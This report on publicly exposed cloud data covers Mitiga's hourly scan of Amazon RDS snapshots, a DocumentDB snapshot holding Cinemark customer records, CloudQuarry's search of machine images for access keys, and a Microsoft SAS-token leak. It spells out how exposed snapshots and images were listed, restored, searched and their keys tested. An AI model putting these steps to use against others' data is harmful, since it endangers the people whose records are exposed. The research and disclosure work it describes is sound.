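In 2022 the Israeli company Mitiga measured how long database snapshots stayed public by checking Amazon's public list every hour for a month. Morris had not reported this for the disks he found. In 2024 Rami McCarthy listed the public snapshots of a less common Amazon database once and narrowed the list to the only one worth opening, which held a cinema chain's customer records.

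Mitiga studied Amazon's Relational Database Service (RDS). There are far fewer public database snapshots than public disk snapshots, but companies are most likely to keep their customer records in a database.

### How Mitiga watched the public list

Mitiga investigates break-ins for companies that use cloud services. Its chief technology officer, Ofer Maor, says in VentureBeat's *Amazon RDS snapshots allow extensive leakage of personally identifiable information (PII)* that the study began with the question of how an intruder could get a database out of a compromised account. One way was to make a snapshot and share it publicly. The researchers then wondered whether this was already happening and how they would detect it.

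Ariel Szarf, Doron Karmi and Lionel Saposnik collected their data from 21 September to 20 October 2022 with a program that did most of the work automatically. The CyberWire's *Amazon RDS may expose PII* quotes its steps, which were roughly these:

1. Every hour, list the public database snapshots in each region.
2. Copy any new ones to Mitiga's own account.
3. Pick out the copies that the program has not yet examined.
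4. Create a database from each copy and reset its main password.
5. Save the names of the tables and columns, and up to 10,000 rows from each table.
6. Delete the database to stop Amazon's charges.

The program skipped seven regions in Africa, Asia, Europe and the Middle East that customers have to switch on themselves, so it missed any snapshots there.

Requesting a copy of a snapshot takes less time than creating a database from it, so it made sense to copy first, before the owner could make the snapshot private again. The owner's database password wasn't needed, because whoever creates a database from a snapshot can set a new one.

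Databases are also easier to search than disks. Morris's program had to rely on file names to pick out files that might contain secrets. In a database, the column names alone often show what kind of data is stored, since a column of email addresses is usually called something like "email".

### How long the snapshots stayed public

Mitiga saw 2,783 public snapshots during the month. According to Dark Reading's *Thousands of Amazon RDS Snapshots Are Leaking Corporate PII*, 810 were public all month and 1,859 for one to two days. That leaves 114 that were public for other lengths of time.

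The Hacker News, which had received a report from Mitiga, gave a conflicting account. It wrote that 810 snapshots were public for anywhere from a few hours to weeks, and just over 250 of those for 30 days. Dark Reading's version seems more likely because it accounts for nearly all of the 2,783 snapshots, a total that The Hacker News does not mention. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon RDS snapshots found to be leaking personal information* (2022) has the same figures as Dark Reading, but the two outlets probably relied on the same blog post by Mitiga, so their agreement adds little evidence. On either account, at least 250 snapshots were public all month.

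Dark Reading's figures, if right, can be used to estimate what a researcher would have seen by listing the snapshots only once that month. A snapshot that is public for one day out of 30 has a one in 30 chance of appearing in a list made at a random time.

| Time public | Seen by Mitiga over the month | Expected in a single count (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole month | 810 | 810 |
| One to two days | 1,859 | 62 to 124 |
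| Other (assumed to be 3 to 29 days) | 114 | 11 to 110 |
| All | 2,783 | 883 to 1,044 |

A single count would therefore have included only about a third of the snapshots and given the wrong impression of how long they usually stay public. Between 78% and 92% of the snapshots in it would have been public all month, although two-thirds of all those Mitiga saw were public for only a day or two. Long exposures make up most of any single count because they are on the list whenever someone looks.

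Duo's 2018 census found 373 database snapshots in a single count, so the comparable figure is the roughly 900 to 1,000 in the table, not Mitiga's 2,783. By this measure the number more than doubled in four years, even though Amazon had contacted owners at the time of the census. If The Hacker News was right, the growth may have been much smaller.

Mitiga's durations cover only the month it studied and leave out any exposure before or after it. A snapshot that had been public for three years until its owner withdrew it on 22 September would look like a brief exposure. The 810 could have been public for a month or for many years. Weigand reported in *Amazon Relational Database Service exposing PII via cloud ‘snapshots’* that one snapshot had been available for several years, and mentioned a database created in 2015 that was still public. However, a database's creation date doesn't show when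 its snapshot became public. Mitiga found one snapshot of a database created in April 2016, but the owner didn't take that snapshot until October 2022.

The hourly check could also miss exposures shorter than an hour. Maor described users who think it is safe to make a snapshot public for a few minutes so that a colleague can copy it. An hourly check has a one in six chance of catching a snapshot that is public for ten minutes, but a thief could check more often.

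### A dating app, a car rental agency and a phone app

The October 2022 snapshot contained a dating app's database and was public for less than four hours. It listed about 2,200 users with their email addresses, dates of birth, links to personal photos and password hashes (scrambled versions of their passwords). Another table contained their private messages. By the time Dark Reading reported on the study, the app no longer existed.

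Mitiga found this snapshot because it checked every hour. Duo's method would almost certainly have missed it. A daily check would have had a one in six chance of catching a four-hour exposure, and a single check at a random time that month a one in 180 chance.

It is not known why the snapshot was public for so short a time. The owner may have shared it briefly on purpose or reacted to a warning from Amazon, which emails customers who make a database snapshot public. When Mitiga tested this, the email arrived after 23 minutes. Someone checking hourly for public snapshots would find 38% of those exposed for only 23 minutes, so the warning can shorten an exposure but not prevent it. The dating app's owner also could not check whether anyone had copied the snapshot, because Amazon did not log this.

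A car rental agency's database was public for the whole month. VentureBeat describes a table of rental transactions with 51 columns, including customers' names, contact details and marital status, the occasion for the rental and the expected delivery date. The table had 10,000 rows, the most that Mitiga's program would save, so the original may have been much larger, and the number of customers affected is unknown. The dating app's figure of 2,200 is below that limit, so it is probably a full count.

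A third database, apparently from a company that made phone apps, was also public all month. It recorded logins to the company's apps, with each user's ID, phone model and access token. An app uses a token to show that a user has already logged in, so someone who copies a valid one may be able to act as that user. Tokens usually expire, and it's unclear from the published descriptions whether these still worked.

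SiliconANGLE adds credit card details and passport numbers to the list of what Mitiga found, without saying which databases they came from.

### Deciding which snapshots to examine

The figure of 2,783 includes tests and snapshots that their owners meant to publish, but SiliconANGLE reported that "thousands of databases" were leaking personal information. In *Oops, I Leaked It Again*, a conference talk about the study, Szarf and Karmi (2023) more carefully described hundreds of databases exposed each month, with extensive leaks of personal information. This description leaves unclear how many of the databases held such information.

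According to McCarthy's summary on ramimac.me, Mitiga narrowed the list to about 650 snapshots, examining only those whose names contained no word suggesting a test and whose accounts had published few or no other snapshots. Choosing accounts with few snapshots follows the same reasoning as starting with Duo's single-snapshot accounts.

If the 650 came from the 2,783 snapshots seen that month, the filter removed 77% of them. It must also have removed at least 65% of the 1,859 snapshots that were public for only a day or two, since 1,209 of those would have failed the filter even if all 650 came from that group.

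This matters because Mitiga's researchers suspected, according to CPO Magazine's *Amazon RDS Snapshots Leaking Troves of Personal Identifiable Information (PII)*, that the brief exposures were more likely than others to contain data that should never have been public. This is plausible, since someone who publishes a dataset for others to use has little reason to withdraw it the next day. But a program that tests a company's backup system might also publish a snapshot and delete it soon afterwards, perhaps every day. Judging by the filter, most of the brief exposures were probably tests or came from accounts that published many snapshots. It is hard to say more without knowing how many of the 650 contained private data and how long each was public.

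The filter can also miss real exposures, such as live customer data that a developer has copied into a database called "test".

Finding the owner was often easy, even without opening the snapshot. Some snapshot names included the company's name. The public list also shows each database's main username, and many of these contained the company's name or an abbreviation of it. Others contained an employee's name, which the researchers looked up on LinkedIn to see where the person worked. They called this method "a little creepy, but useful", according to Dark Reading. A thief could use the same method to pick out the companies most likely to pay a ransom.

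### From 634 snapshots to one

McCarthy wanted to apply this kind of research to a service that nobody seemed to have examined. He chose DocumentDB, which he described as Amazon's version of MongoDB, a popular database that stores records as documents instead of as rows in a table. In May 2024 he listed its public snapshots in 28 regions and got 634 results. His post on ramimac.me shows how he reduced them:

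| Step | Snapshots left |
|---|---:|
| All results | 634 |
| Keep only DocumentDB snapshots | 52 |
| Remove default and test names | 22 |
| Remove empty snapshots | 1 |

Only 52 of the 634 results were DocumentDB snapshots, according to a field in each result that named the type of database. DocumentDB is built on the same interface as RDS, so the command for listing its snapshots also returned those of other databases. McCarthy did not examine the other 582, so his study does not show that only one snapshot in 634 was a problem.

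He then looked at the names. Twenty-seven began with "mydocumentdbcluster", which suggests a placeholder rather than a name chosen for a real system. Another three contained "test", "qa" or "uat", which all refer to testing. His filter also excluded names beginning with "canarybootstrap" and "pb2keventcanary". Programmers often call an automated check a canary. None of the 52 DocumentDB snapshots had these names, so McCarthy had presumably noticed them among the other results. If similar checks were running in 2022, they could account for some of the snapshots that Mitiga saw for only a day or two.

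Of the 22 that remained, 21 had a size of zero. Size would have been a better first filter than names, but Amazon showed it only on its website, not to McCarthy's program. He seems to have checked the size of only those 22, and not of the 30 he had excluded for having default or test names. Some of those 30 could have held real data, since developers sometimes test software on a copy of the live database, so the one exposure he found is a minimum for DocumentDB.

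The remaining snapshot, about 3.5 terabytes in size, was in Amazon's US East region in Virginia. Its owner had created it on 14 March 2024, but McCarthy wrote that it had been public for only a few days when he did his research. He did not explain how he knew this. If he was right, the same search a couple of weeks earlier would have found no exposure among the snapshots he checked. He concluded that continuous monitoring like Mitiga's would probably find more short exposures.

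### The error in Amazon's documentation

A reader of McCarthy's post found a documentation error and helped Amazon fix it. McCarthy does not say what the error was, but it was probably in an example that Amazon supplied with its command-line tool, a program for controlling Amazon's cloud by typing commands.

An older copy of AWS's example for the *modify-db-cluster-snapshot-attribute* command shows how to share a DocumentDB snapshot with three accounts, each identified by a 12-digit number. But the list of accounts begins with the word "all", which makes the snapshot public. An administrator who put in colleagues' account numbers and left "all" in place would have shared the snapshot with every AWS customer.

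He might have noticed, because the command's output also lists "all". In its AWS command reference, Amazon warned customers not to use the word for snapshots that contain private information. The next example in the older copy removed "all" and one of the account numbers, so someone who ran both commands would have ended up sharing the snapshot with only two accounts. Someone who copied the first command and stopped there, as people often do with examples, would have left the snapshot public.

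This mistake differs from choosing "public" for convenience because the administrator had looked up account numbers and would have had good reason to think that only those accounts had access.

The example also fits what McCarthy found. People trying out a command are likely to use a database that is empty or has a default name, and at least 48 of the 52 snapshots fitted one of those descriptions. There is no evidence that the owner of the large snapshot followed the example.

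AWS's guide *Sharing Amazon DocumentDB cluster snapshots* still has a confusing passage. The example command only adds two accounts, but according to the explanation above it, the command also removes "all" and so makes the snapshot private. An owner who ran it to correct a public snapshot would leave the snapshot public.

### What was in the Cinemark database

McCarthy restored the large snapshot in his own account, reset the password as Mitiga had done, and connected. The snapshot contained a single database of 3.56 TiB (about 3.9 terabytes), called "Cinemark". The data appeared to belong to the Brazilian business of Cinemark, a cinema chain listed on the New York Stock Exchange.

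The collection of users, the equivalent of a table, had 8,418,642 records going back to about 2010. Each had some combination of name, email address, home address, phone number, date of birth, gender, IP address and CPF, the Brazilian taxpayer number. A password field contained a short hash. Some people may have registered more than once, so the number of people affected could be lower. But it was probably thousands of times the number in the dating app's database, so counting exposed snapshots is a poor way to estimate how many people were harmed.

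Another collection had 10,752,176 payment records. These included the cardholder's name, the card's expiry date, its last four digits and the opening digits that identify the bank. A thief could not have made purchases with these details alone, but could have used them to impersonate the bank convincingly in a phone call to a customer.

The database also contained a collection of payment card tokens, which stand in for card numbers, and three more collections whose names marked them as copies of it. One name included the date 1 July 2022. Someone had apparently made that copy as a precaution, and it was still there when Cinemark's snapshot was taken 20 months later. Deleting records from the main collection would not have removed them from the copies, which were also in the snapshot.

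McCarthy's post describes commands that count the records in a collection and show one example, which is enough to establish what a database contains and roughly how many people it affects. Mitiga's program saved up to 10,000 rows from every table, which meant storing the personal details of many strangers. Its researchers had to automate the work because they had hundreds of databases to check, but column names and a few sample rows would probably have been enough for most databases.

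### Eight days without an answer

On 16 May 2024 McCarthy emailed Cinemark's security address, but the email bounced. He found no published security contact, no programme for reporting weaknesses and no security.txt, a file some companies put on their websites to tell researchers whom to contact. The next day he tried to contact people on LinkedIn who seemed to be in charge of the company's security. On 20 May he emailed the support address, but that email also bounced, and he messaged the company's Twitter account. He got no reply on LinkedIn or Twitter.

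McCarthy had also asked Amazon on 16 May to help him notify Cinemark or resolve the exposure. After some back and forth, Amazon said on 20 May that it could not resolve the problem and that the customer had to. It added that the customer "may not be aware of" its security recommendations. That is a reason for Amazon to contact the customer, and it had a way to reach the account's owner that McCarthy lacked.

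Amazon has an argument for leaving a snapshot public, because the customer may have meant to publish it, and withdrawing it could break something that depends on it. That argument is much weaker against forwarding a researcher's report to the customer. McCarthy noted that Amazon had forwarded such reports in the past, but he could not tell how it decided which ones.

McCarthy published his post on 24 May, eight days after his first email. Within a few hours, Cinemark had fixed the problem and someone had replied to him on LinkedIn. His earlier messages may have got through by then, but the post more likely prompted the response, since he had heard nothing for a week.

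Publishing the post was also risky because the snapshot was still public. The post named Cinemark, gave the snapshot's region, size and creation date, and included code for listing such snapshots. For those few hours, any reader could have found the snapshot and copied it to their own account. McCarthy had first tried several reasonable ways to reach the company, and leaving the snapshot public indefinitely would also have been dangerous. But he could have withheld the details that made the snapshot easy to find. Naming the company and describing the data would probably have got its attention just as quickly.

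## CloudQuarry's search of public machine images, 2023 to 2024

In January 2021 the security researcher Dolev Farhi published a search of public machine images in one Amazon region. According to ramimac.me, he analysed 60,000 images and found various credentials. According to Security Café, he selected images by keyword, so he may have filtered 60,000 images and opened far fewer disks. A keyword search takes little effort because anyone can read an image's name and description without starting it, but it misses every image with an uninformative name.

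While reviewing the security of a client's Amazon account, Eduard Agavriloae noticed that many of its machine images were public. He asked to look inside them, but the client refused. He wondered how many other companies had published images with secrets in them, and he and Matei Josephs tried to find out in a project they called CloudQuarry. They wanted to cover every Amazon region. They published the results in May 2024, and Security Café's researchers presented them at DEF CON that August.

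### From 3.2 million images to 26,778

In December 2023 they listed the public images in 27 regions, which took a few hours and produced 11 GB of descriptions. The list covered 3,173,232 images, more than four times as many as Duo had counted in 2018. Many were old. Since 2021 Amazon has automatically deprecated public images two years after their creation. Deprecated images no longer appear on its website, but anyone can still find and start them from the command line.

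Most of the images on the list were of little interest. In a random sample of 1,000, 41% belonged to a single account. The researchers therefore removed the images that seemed least likely to contain working secrets, along with some they could not read or afford to search.

| Images removed | Images left | Reason |
|---|---:|---|
| None | 3,173,232 | |
| Those in Amazon's marketplace | about 1.5 million | Verified vendors publish them on purpose, and customers use them daily |
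| Those owned by Amazon | about 1 million | Amazon presumably knows what it publishes |
| The older type, stored in S3 | 998,339 (calculated) | The researchers could not start them |
| Those from accounts with more than 50 images | 27,858 | The owners are probably unofficial vendors |
| Those with more than three disks, or any disk over 200 GB | 26,778 | They would take too long and cost too much to search |

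The researchers admitted that this filter gave Amazon the benefit of the doubt. CloudQuarry did not look for deleted files, so even without the filter it would have missed files like those Balduzzi and colleagues recovered from an official Amazon image. Leaving out the older type of image may have missed more finds per image, because Bugiel and colleagues had found access keys on that type almost four times as often, but there were only about 5,000 of these older images.

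Most of the reduction came from the limit of 50 images per account, which removed 488 accounts with 970,481 images, an average of about 2,000 per account. The researchers had looked at the accounts with the most images and found what seemed to be vendors releasing one version after another. To choose a cut-off, they assumed that nobody would accidentally leave more than two images public in every region, which comes to about 50.

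This follows the same reasoning as starting with Duo's single-snapshot accounts and has the same weakness, because a company that automatically publishes an image every night will pass 50 within two months. The client that prompted the study had "many" public images, and it too would have been excluded if that meant more than 50.

The last filter removed only 1,080 images, some of them extreme. One had 28 disks, and others had disks as large as 20 TB.

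Morris's estimate seems to assume that exposures are spread evenly across regions. It is probably too high if disk snapshots are distributed like images from small accounts, which seem to cluster in certain regions much more than the full list of images does. The full list was spread fairly evenly, with only 6% in the largest region, US East in Virginia, probably because vendors copy each release to many regions. Even the smallest region had 19,072 images. But the researchers mention testing their method on a region with 30, which was presumably the number left there after filtering. The average region still had almost 1,000 at that point.

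### Reading the disks

Copying the snapshot behind an image rarely worked, because most of those snapshots were not public. The researchers also could not log in to servers they started from the images, because they could not add their own login key and Amazon's remote management software seemed to be out of date on most of the images. They could start a server, take a new snapshot of its disk and download that, which they recommend for checking a single image. For thousands of images, the downloads would have taken too much time and storage.

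The CloudQuarry researchers eventually settled on much the same method that Bugiel and colleagues had used in 2011, moving the disk from each server they started to a second server, which they called the Secret Searcher. Their program saved the relevant files and then deleted the disk.

Most of the servers started from images had no public internet address, which saved money and prevented software in the image from contacting the image's owner. The researchers also thought it had kept Amazon from noticing and blocking them. But a large share of the images would not start this way, so the program ran those on a different type of server with a public address. If one of those images contained software that contacted the owner on startup, the owner could have learned that a stranger was using the image.

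The researchers first expected to spend $10,000 but spent a little over $500, or about two cents per image. Security Café does not report how many images failed to start or had disks the program could not read, so the 26,778 images the researchers tried are an upper limit on the number they searched.

### What the program collected

Programs that look for secrets inside files were too slow. One took 10 to 15 minutes on an 8 GB image, and another took 30. Even at 10 minutes per image, one server would have needed six months for the whole list. The researchers therefore chose files by name, as Morris had done, and left closer inspection for later.

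Their program skipped the standard Windows folders and collected files smaller than 25 MB with names such as "config.php" and ".env", which web applications use for their settings. It also copied certain folders whole, regardless of size, including ".aws", where Amazon's tools store access keys, ".ssh", which holds login keys, and ".git", where the program Git keeps a software project's history. In early tests, .git folders of more than 8 GB filled the Secret Searcher's disk and crashed it. Outside those folders, the program left larger files behind, which would include the main files of most large AI models.

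The published command seems to have a gap in its list of file names. It searches for a file named exactly "_history", but Linux usually saves the commands an administrator types under a name like ".bash_history". If the researchers ran the command as printed, they missed most command histories. Balduzzi and colleagues had found 74 credentials in such files.

The researchers also worried about missing things, so the program saved a list of nearly all the files on each disk and their locations. Anyone with these lists can find which images contain another type of file without reopening the disks. The lists don't include the files' contents.

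### 121 working access keys

The search took a little over two weeks and collected about 500 GB. More than 400 GB was Git repositories, the folders in which Git stores a project's code and its past versions. If a programmer writes a password into the code and later deletes it, the password remains in the repository. Josephs had expected to find credentials there, while Agavriloae was sceptical. The repositories contained more working Amazon access keys than all the other files combined.

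To test a key, the researchers asked Amazon which user it belonged to, a request that reveals nothing stored in the account. More than 60 keys from settings files worked, as did more than 100 from repositories. Removing duplicates left 121 working keys, including 20 root keys with full control of an account. Elsewhere in their post, the researchers count 18 root keys and do not explain the difference. They also mention "over 200" valid credentials, a figure McCarthy repeated, but this presumably counts some keys more than once.

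CloudQuarry found one working key for every 221 images, or about 0.45 per hundred. The academic groups had found 1.3 to 1.6 per hundred in 2011. The studies measured different things, so the lower rate doesn't show that publishers had become three times as careful. CloudQuarry counted only keys that still worked, which lowers its rate. It also searched old versions of code and left out the big vendors, which should raise it.

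The share of root keys is easier to compare. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, reported in *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (2026) that 16.6% of 64,024 leaked Amazon keys were root keys. The leaked keys came from places like Git histories and public datasets. CloudQuarry's share was 17%, or 15% if the lower count is right. Chandrapal Badshah searched container images, another type of software package, in Amazon's registry in 2024 and found 111 working keys, of which 14 (13%) were root keys, according to ramimac.me. The high proportion of root keys is therefore not unique to machine images.

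The keys CloudQuarry found belonged to companies in fields including financial technology, aerospace research and satellite navigation. The researchers did not investigate whether the accounts ran live systems or were only for development, which greatly affects how much harm a thief could do. Truffle Security's figures suggest that most leaked keys give access to very little. Among the roughly 1,000 keys that let it see an account's spending, the median account had spent three cents in July 2026. But 50 accounts had spent more than $1,000 that month, and a thief with many keys could check them all and keep the most valuable.

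### Two million hits from a scanner

The researchers spent about 48 hours running Gitleaks, a program that searches for secrets, on the Git repositories they had collected. Some of its results look far more alarming than 121 keys:

| Type of match | Matches |
|---|---:|
| Generic API key | 2,077,989 |
| Amazon credential | 105,322 |
| Private key | 23,738 |
| Stripe key | 937 |

An API key is an application key, like those Morris found in 2019. A scanner like Gitleaks reports text that has the form of a key without testing whether it works. A match for a "generic" key can be little more than a random-looking string next to a word like "key". Matches can include examples from documentation, keys that their owners cancelled years ago, and duplicates from a repository that appears on several images. The researchers had also not separated private repositories from copies of public ones, which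 contain plenty of sample code.

The researchers found a little over 100 working keys among the 105,322 matches in the Amazon row, or about one in a thousand. Most of the Stripe keys were test keys, which the payment company gives its customers and which can't move real money. Slightly more than ten were live. When the researchers published, they had checked only about half of the credential types that Gitleaks had reported, so the number of working credentials was probably higher than they could confirm, though it could still be a tiny fraction of two million.

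The researchers found a working key to a Stripe account that seemed to have a balance of $3,171,708. They then read in Stripe's documentation that the figure was in cents, so the real balance was $31,717.08.

The company did not answer the researchers' first email about this key. They then made a payment to the company and used the key to refund themselves, which proved that a thief could move money out of the account. This test went further than their tests of the Amazon keys because it changed something in a stranger's account, even though the balance had already shown that the key worked. They emailed the chief executive to explain the danger, and he replied. The company fixed the problem soon afterwards.

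### Warning the owners

A working access key doesn't include its owner's name, so the researchers used the keys to look up the contact details that customers can enter in their Amazon accounts. Only about five accounts had a usable email address. About 70 others listed a website, where the researchers had to look for a contact address or form. The remaining accounts gave too little information, or the key did not have permission to read it.

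They wrote to more than 70 companies, and after 90 days they had about five replies. All but ten of the keys still worked.

The researchers sometimes struggled to reach the right person. One small company's website offered no contact option except booking a sales meeting, so they booked one and presented the problem there. The company seemed frightened and thanked them. A medical institution directed them to an investigation board, where someone from human resources closed the case without asking for details. When a financial technology company ignored their report that an access token opened its private code, they contacted the national computer emergency team in its country.

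The lack of replies doesn't necessarily mean that the companies were neglectful. In the first email, the researchers told the company that it was exposing a credential, called the risk critical and asked where to send the details. They had good reason to withhold the details, since they weren't sure that they were writing to the real owner. But an employee who reads general enquiries could easily mistake such an email from a stranger for a scam, and many of the emails may never have reached anyone who could judge them.

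The researchers then gave Amazon a partly redacted list of the keys that still worked, and it quickly notified the owners. Two weeks later, 58 keys still worked, a drop of almost half. In the 90 days before that, the number had fallen by only 8%. Apparently, most of the owners who acted could have fixed the problem earlier but needed a warning to reach them from a company they knew.

The other 58 keys are better evidence of neglect, though two weeks is not long and some of Amazon's emails may have gone to addresses that nobody reads any more. Truffle Security's study covers a longer period. When Amazon detects a leaked key, it can attach a restriction to the user the key belongs to. In August 2026, 112 keys that still worked carried a version of the restriction that Amazon had stopped applying in 2023, so their owners had done nothing for about three years or more after Amazon notified them.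 Of the 10,616 leaked keys retested in the study, 88% still worked. The median age of the working keys, where it was known, was five years. This doesn't show how owners respond to warnings about public images in particular, but it makes a slow response in CloudQuarry's remaining cases seem likely.

These figures all concern keys. An owner who only cancelled the key in 2024 would have disappeared from CloudQuarry's count even though the image, with its source code and other passwords, stayed public. When AWS contacted owners of such images in 2011, it asked them to make the image private as well as change the credentials.

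### Whether anyone publishes an image by accident

Agavriloae and Josephs thought owners could hardly publish an image by accident. An owner first had to switch off a setting that blocks public sharing for the whole account and wait ten minutes. Amazon then displayed a warning about the risks, and the owner had to type "confirm". The researchers concluded that a lack of awareness was the more likely cause of the exposures.

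The researchers described the process as it was when they wrote. Amazon made the blocking setting a default only in October 2023, two months before they compiled their list, and images that were already public stayed public. Probably few of the owners they studied had gone through all these steps.

The researchers' explanation is more convincing for what the images contain. Datadog's *Publicly shared AMI* says that secrets, command histories and pieces of code often end up in images through companies' build processes. The person who types "confirm" may therefore know that the image will be public but not that it contains a repository. Even someone who checks the current code may miss a password that a colleague deleted but that remains in the repository's history. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers received too few replies from owners to measure how often it applies.

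They also suspected that some companies publish images only briefly, as Mitiga had seen with databases, and suggested running the search continuously.

The CloudQuarry researchers asked Amazon to limit how many strangers' images one account can start in a short period, but got no definite answer. They acknowledged that a thief could get around such a limit by using several accounts. They were at first unsure whether to release their program, but later published a modified version called CloudShovel. Its PyPI page describes it as a tool for searching both public and private images, so a company can also use it to check an image before sharing it.

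### The same search on Azure and Google Cloud

*Azure CloudQuarry* (Tita, 2024) repeated the search on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Azure had about 52,000 public marketplace images from approved providers and 6,000 community images, which anyone can publish. Tita left out the well-known providers and searched 10,000 marketplace images and 5,000 community images. Azure lets customers create a disk directly from an image, so he did not have to start a server from each one. The work took nine days and cost about 90 euros.

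He found seven working Amazon access keys, one of them with administrator rights, as well as two tokens for the code-sharing site GitHub and one that could send emails through the service SendGrid. He also found many database passwords and login keys that he could not test. None of the affected providers answered him. A disk on one company's cloud can hold a key to an account on another's, so a customer who checks only their Amazon disks may miss an exposed Amazon key.

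Seven keys in 15,000 images is about a tenth of CloudQuarry's rate. Part of the difference is because Tita included marketplace images and CloudQuarry's Amazon study did not. But even if all seven keys came from the 5,000 community images, the rate would be less than a third of CloudQuarry's. A fairer comparison would also count working Azure credentials, since Azure customers have less reason to keep Amazon keys on their servers. Tita searched for Azure credentials but reported no working ones.

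In *GCP CloudQuarry*, Agavriloae and Josephs reported finding no secrets in Google Cloud's public images. They listed 12,893 images and were able to read 8,437 of them. They collected more than 100 GB of files with any of 150 extensions often associated with secrets, and scanned them several times. A Google employee, anilnandigam (2025), had shared the result on a Google forum by 15 August 2025 in *Google Cloud Public Image Scans*.

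Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from Amazon, because at CloudQuarry's rate, 8,437 images would have contained about 38 working Amazon keys. At the Azure rate they would have contained about four, so the difference from Azure is less certain. Some of Google's images are also versions of the same operating system and don't count as independent tests, which adds to the uncertainty.

Only marketplace vendors and approved publishers can make an image public on Google's cloud. Agavriloae and Josephs credited Google's "validation policies" and wondered whether Google scans images for secrets before publication, but the limit on who can publish could explain the result without a scan. An administrator can't share a backup with a contractor by publishing it as an image on Google's cloud, so the sort of image that contained the Amazon keys never gets into the catalogue. The closest equivalent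 on Amazon is the 1.6 million marketplace images that CloudQuarry left out on the assumption that they contained no secrets. Searching a sample of those would show whether approved publishers are equally careful on Amazon or whether Google does more to keep secrets out.

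## Disk backups exposed by Microsoft AI researchers, 2023

In June 2023 the cloud security company Wiz found backups of two Microsoft employees' workstations in online storage belonging to Microsoft's AI researchers. The researchers had meant to share open-source AI models, but the download link they published also gave access to 38 terabytes of private data. This is the closest documented case to an AI developer exposing its own disk backups.

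The backups were exposed through a storage link rather than a public snapshot, so they never appeared on a list like Amazon's. The case is relevant because workstation backups tend to contain the same sorts of secrets as server snapshots.

### How a link to a few models opened everything

According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, Wiz was scanning the internet for misconfigured storage when it found a Microsoft project on GitHub called "robust-models-transfer". The project offered code and models for image recognition, with instructions to download the models from a storage account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. An Azure storage account holds files, much like a group of S3 buckets.

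The download address included a Shared Access Signature (SAS) token, a string of characters that gives access to anyone who has it. Whoever creates a token chooses what it opens (one file, a container of files or the whole storage account), what its holder can do there, and when it expires. The creator's browser then fetches the storage account's master key from Azure and uses it to sign these choices.

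The token can therefore allow far more than the address suggests. Someone who followed Microsoft's instructions received a model file, but the token covered the whole storage account, so they could also have listed and downloaded everything else in it. A properly limited token would have downloaded the models in the same way, so normal use of the link would not have revealed the mistake.

Like the customers who left credentials in public machine images, the researchers published more than they realised.

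### What the storage account contained

Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees in the backups. Wiz told The Stack that it scanned a small part of the data and found private login keys and credentials for Azure and the workplace chat service Slack. It also found keys to Azure storage accounts. Such a key gives full access to its account, so a thief could have used one exposed account to get into others if the keys still worked. Wiz did not report testing them.

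Microsoft (2023) described the data as backups of two former employees' "workstation profiles" and their messages with colleagues. That explains how backups of two computers could contain messages from 359 people, most of whom may never have used the storage account.

Wiz called the same data a disk backup. Microsoft's term, "profile", usually means a user's own files and settings, not the whole disk. If that term is exact, the backups probably didn't include deleted files, which a snapshot can contain.

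It is also unclear what filled most of the 38 terabytes, since two ordinary workstations would hold much less. Neither company mentioned any unreleased AI models.

### Permission to change the models

The token gave its holder full control, so a stranger could have deleted or overwritten files as well as read them. Public snapshots do not carry this risk, because strangers can only copy them.

The risk was greater because, as Wiz noted, the researchers had saved the models in pickle, a Python format that can run code when someone opens a file. An attacker could have replaced a model with one containing malicious code, which would have run on the computer of anyone who downloaded and opened it. Users would have had little reason to be suspicious, since Microsoft's own instructions had directed them to the files. Wiz did not report finding any altered models.

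### Almost three years online

Wiz published a timeline of the case:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 July 2020 | The token first appears on GitHub, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021 |
| 6 October 2021 | The expiry date changes to 6 October 2051 |
| 22 June 2023 | Wiz reports the exposure to Microsoft |
| 24 June 2023 | Microsoft revokes the token |
| 7 July 2023 | A replacement token appears on GitHub |
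| 16 August 2023 | Microsoft finishes investigating the possible effects |
| 18 September 2023 | The case becomes public |

The project's link was live for almost three years, but the backups may have been exposed for less time. The timeline doesn't show when they entered the storage account, or whether the first token also opened all of it. If only the second token did, the backups were exposed for at most about 20 months. A thief would still have had plenty of time to download all 38 terabytes, which takes about three and a half days at one gigabit per second.

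The researchers had a good opportunity to catch the mistake in October 2021, when the link expired. The next day, presumably after noticing that the downloads had stopped working, someone made the easiest repair and extended the expiry date by 30 years.

Microsoft's post recommends that SAS links expire within an hour. That works for a file sent to a colleague, but not for a public download that has to stay available for years. Wiz's advice to keep public files in a separate storage account suits this case better, because even a token with too much access would then expose only files meant for the public. Alestic prefers to build a public disk separately for the same reason.

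Once Wiz reported the problem, Microsoft fixed it in two days. Wiz could send its report to Microsoft's security response centre, whereas McCarthy and the CloudQuarry researchers often struggled to find anyone to tell. Revoking the token was still awkward, because the only way to cancel a token of this type is to replace the key that signed it, which also disables every other token signed with that key. The project's public link seems to have been broken for 13 days.

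### Why Microsoft missed the link

Wiz's main criticism was that administrators cannot list these tokens. The browser creates them without Azure recording the event, and the storage account still appears private. By contrast, an owner of public snapshots can look up which ones are public.

Administrators can see when someone uses a token only if they have turned on detailed logging for that storage account, which costs extra. By default, Azure keeps summary figures for up to 93 days, less than a tenth of the time the link was live. People also used the link legitimately to download models, so some traffic would have looked normal.

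Microsoft could also have found the link through its regular scan of the company's public code, because the token was in a public GitHub project. The scan had detected the token, but Microsoft wrongly marked the finding as a false positive. After Wiz's report, Microsoft corrected the fault and extended GitHub's checks to cover any SAS token with excessive permissions or an expiry date too far in the future. These scans can't find tokens shared privately.

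Wiz's co-founder Ami Luttwak told The Record that cases like this were increasingly hard to monitor because so many teams share large amounts of data with colleagues or open-source projects. His explanation is plausible, but one case doesn't show that AI researchers make this mistake more often than other people. The security company Trend Micro also described overly permissive SAS tokens at Microsoft that could have let outsiders replace ordinary software files.

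In comments in Trend Micro's article, Microsoft told researchers to report a suspicious token without using it to open other people's data. This rule protects the data's owners, but a researcher who had followed it in 2023 could not have discovered the workstation backups. The public would have had to rely on Microsoft to describe what was exposed.

### Microsoft's assessment and Wiz's

Microsoft said that "no customer data was exposed, and no other internal services were put at risk". Wiz called the case a major data leak but did not report finding customer data.

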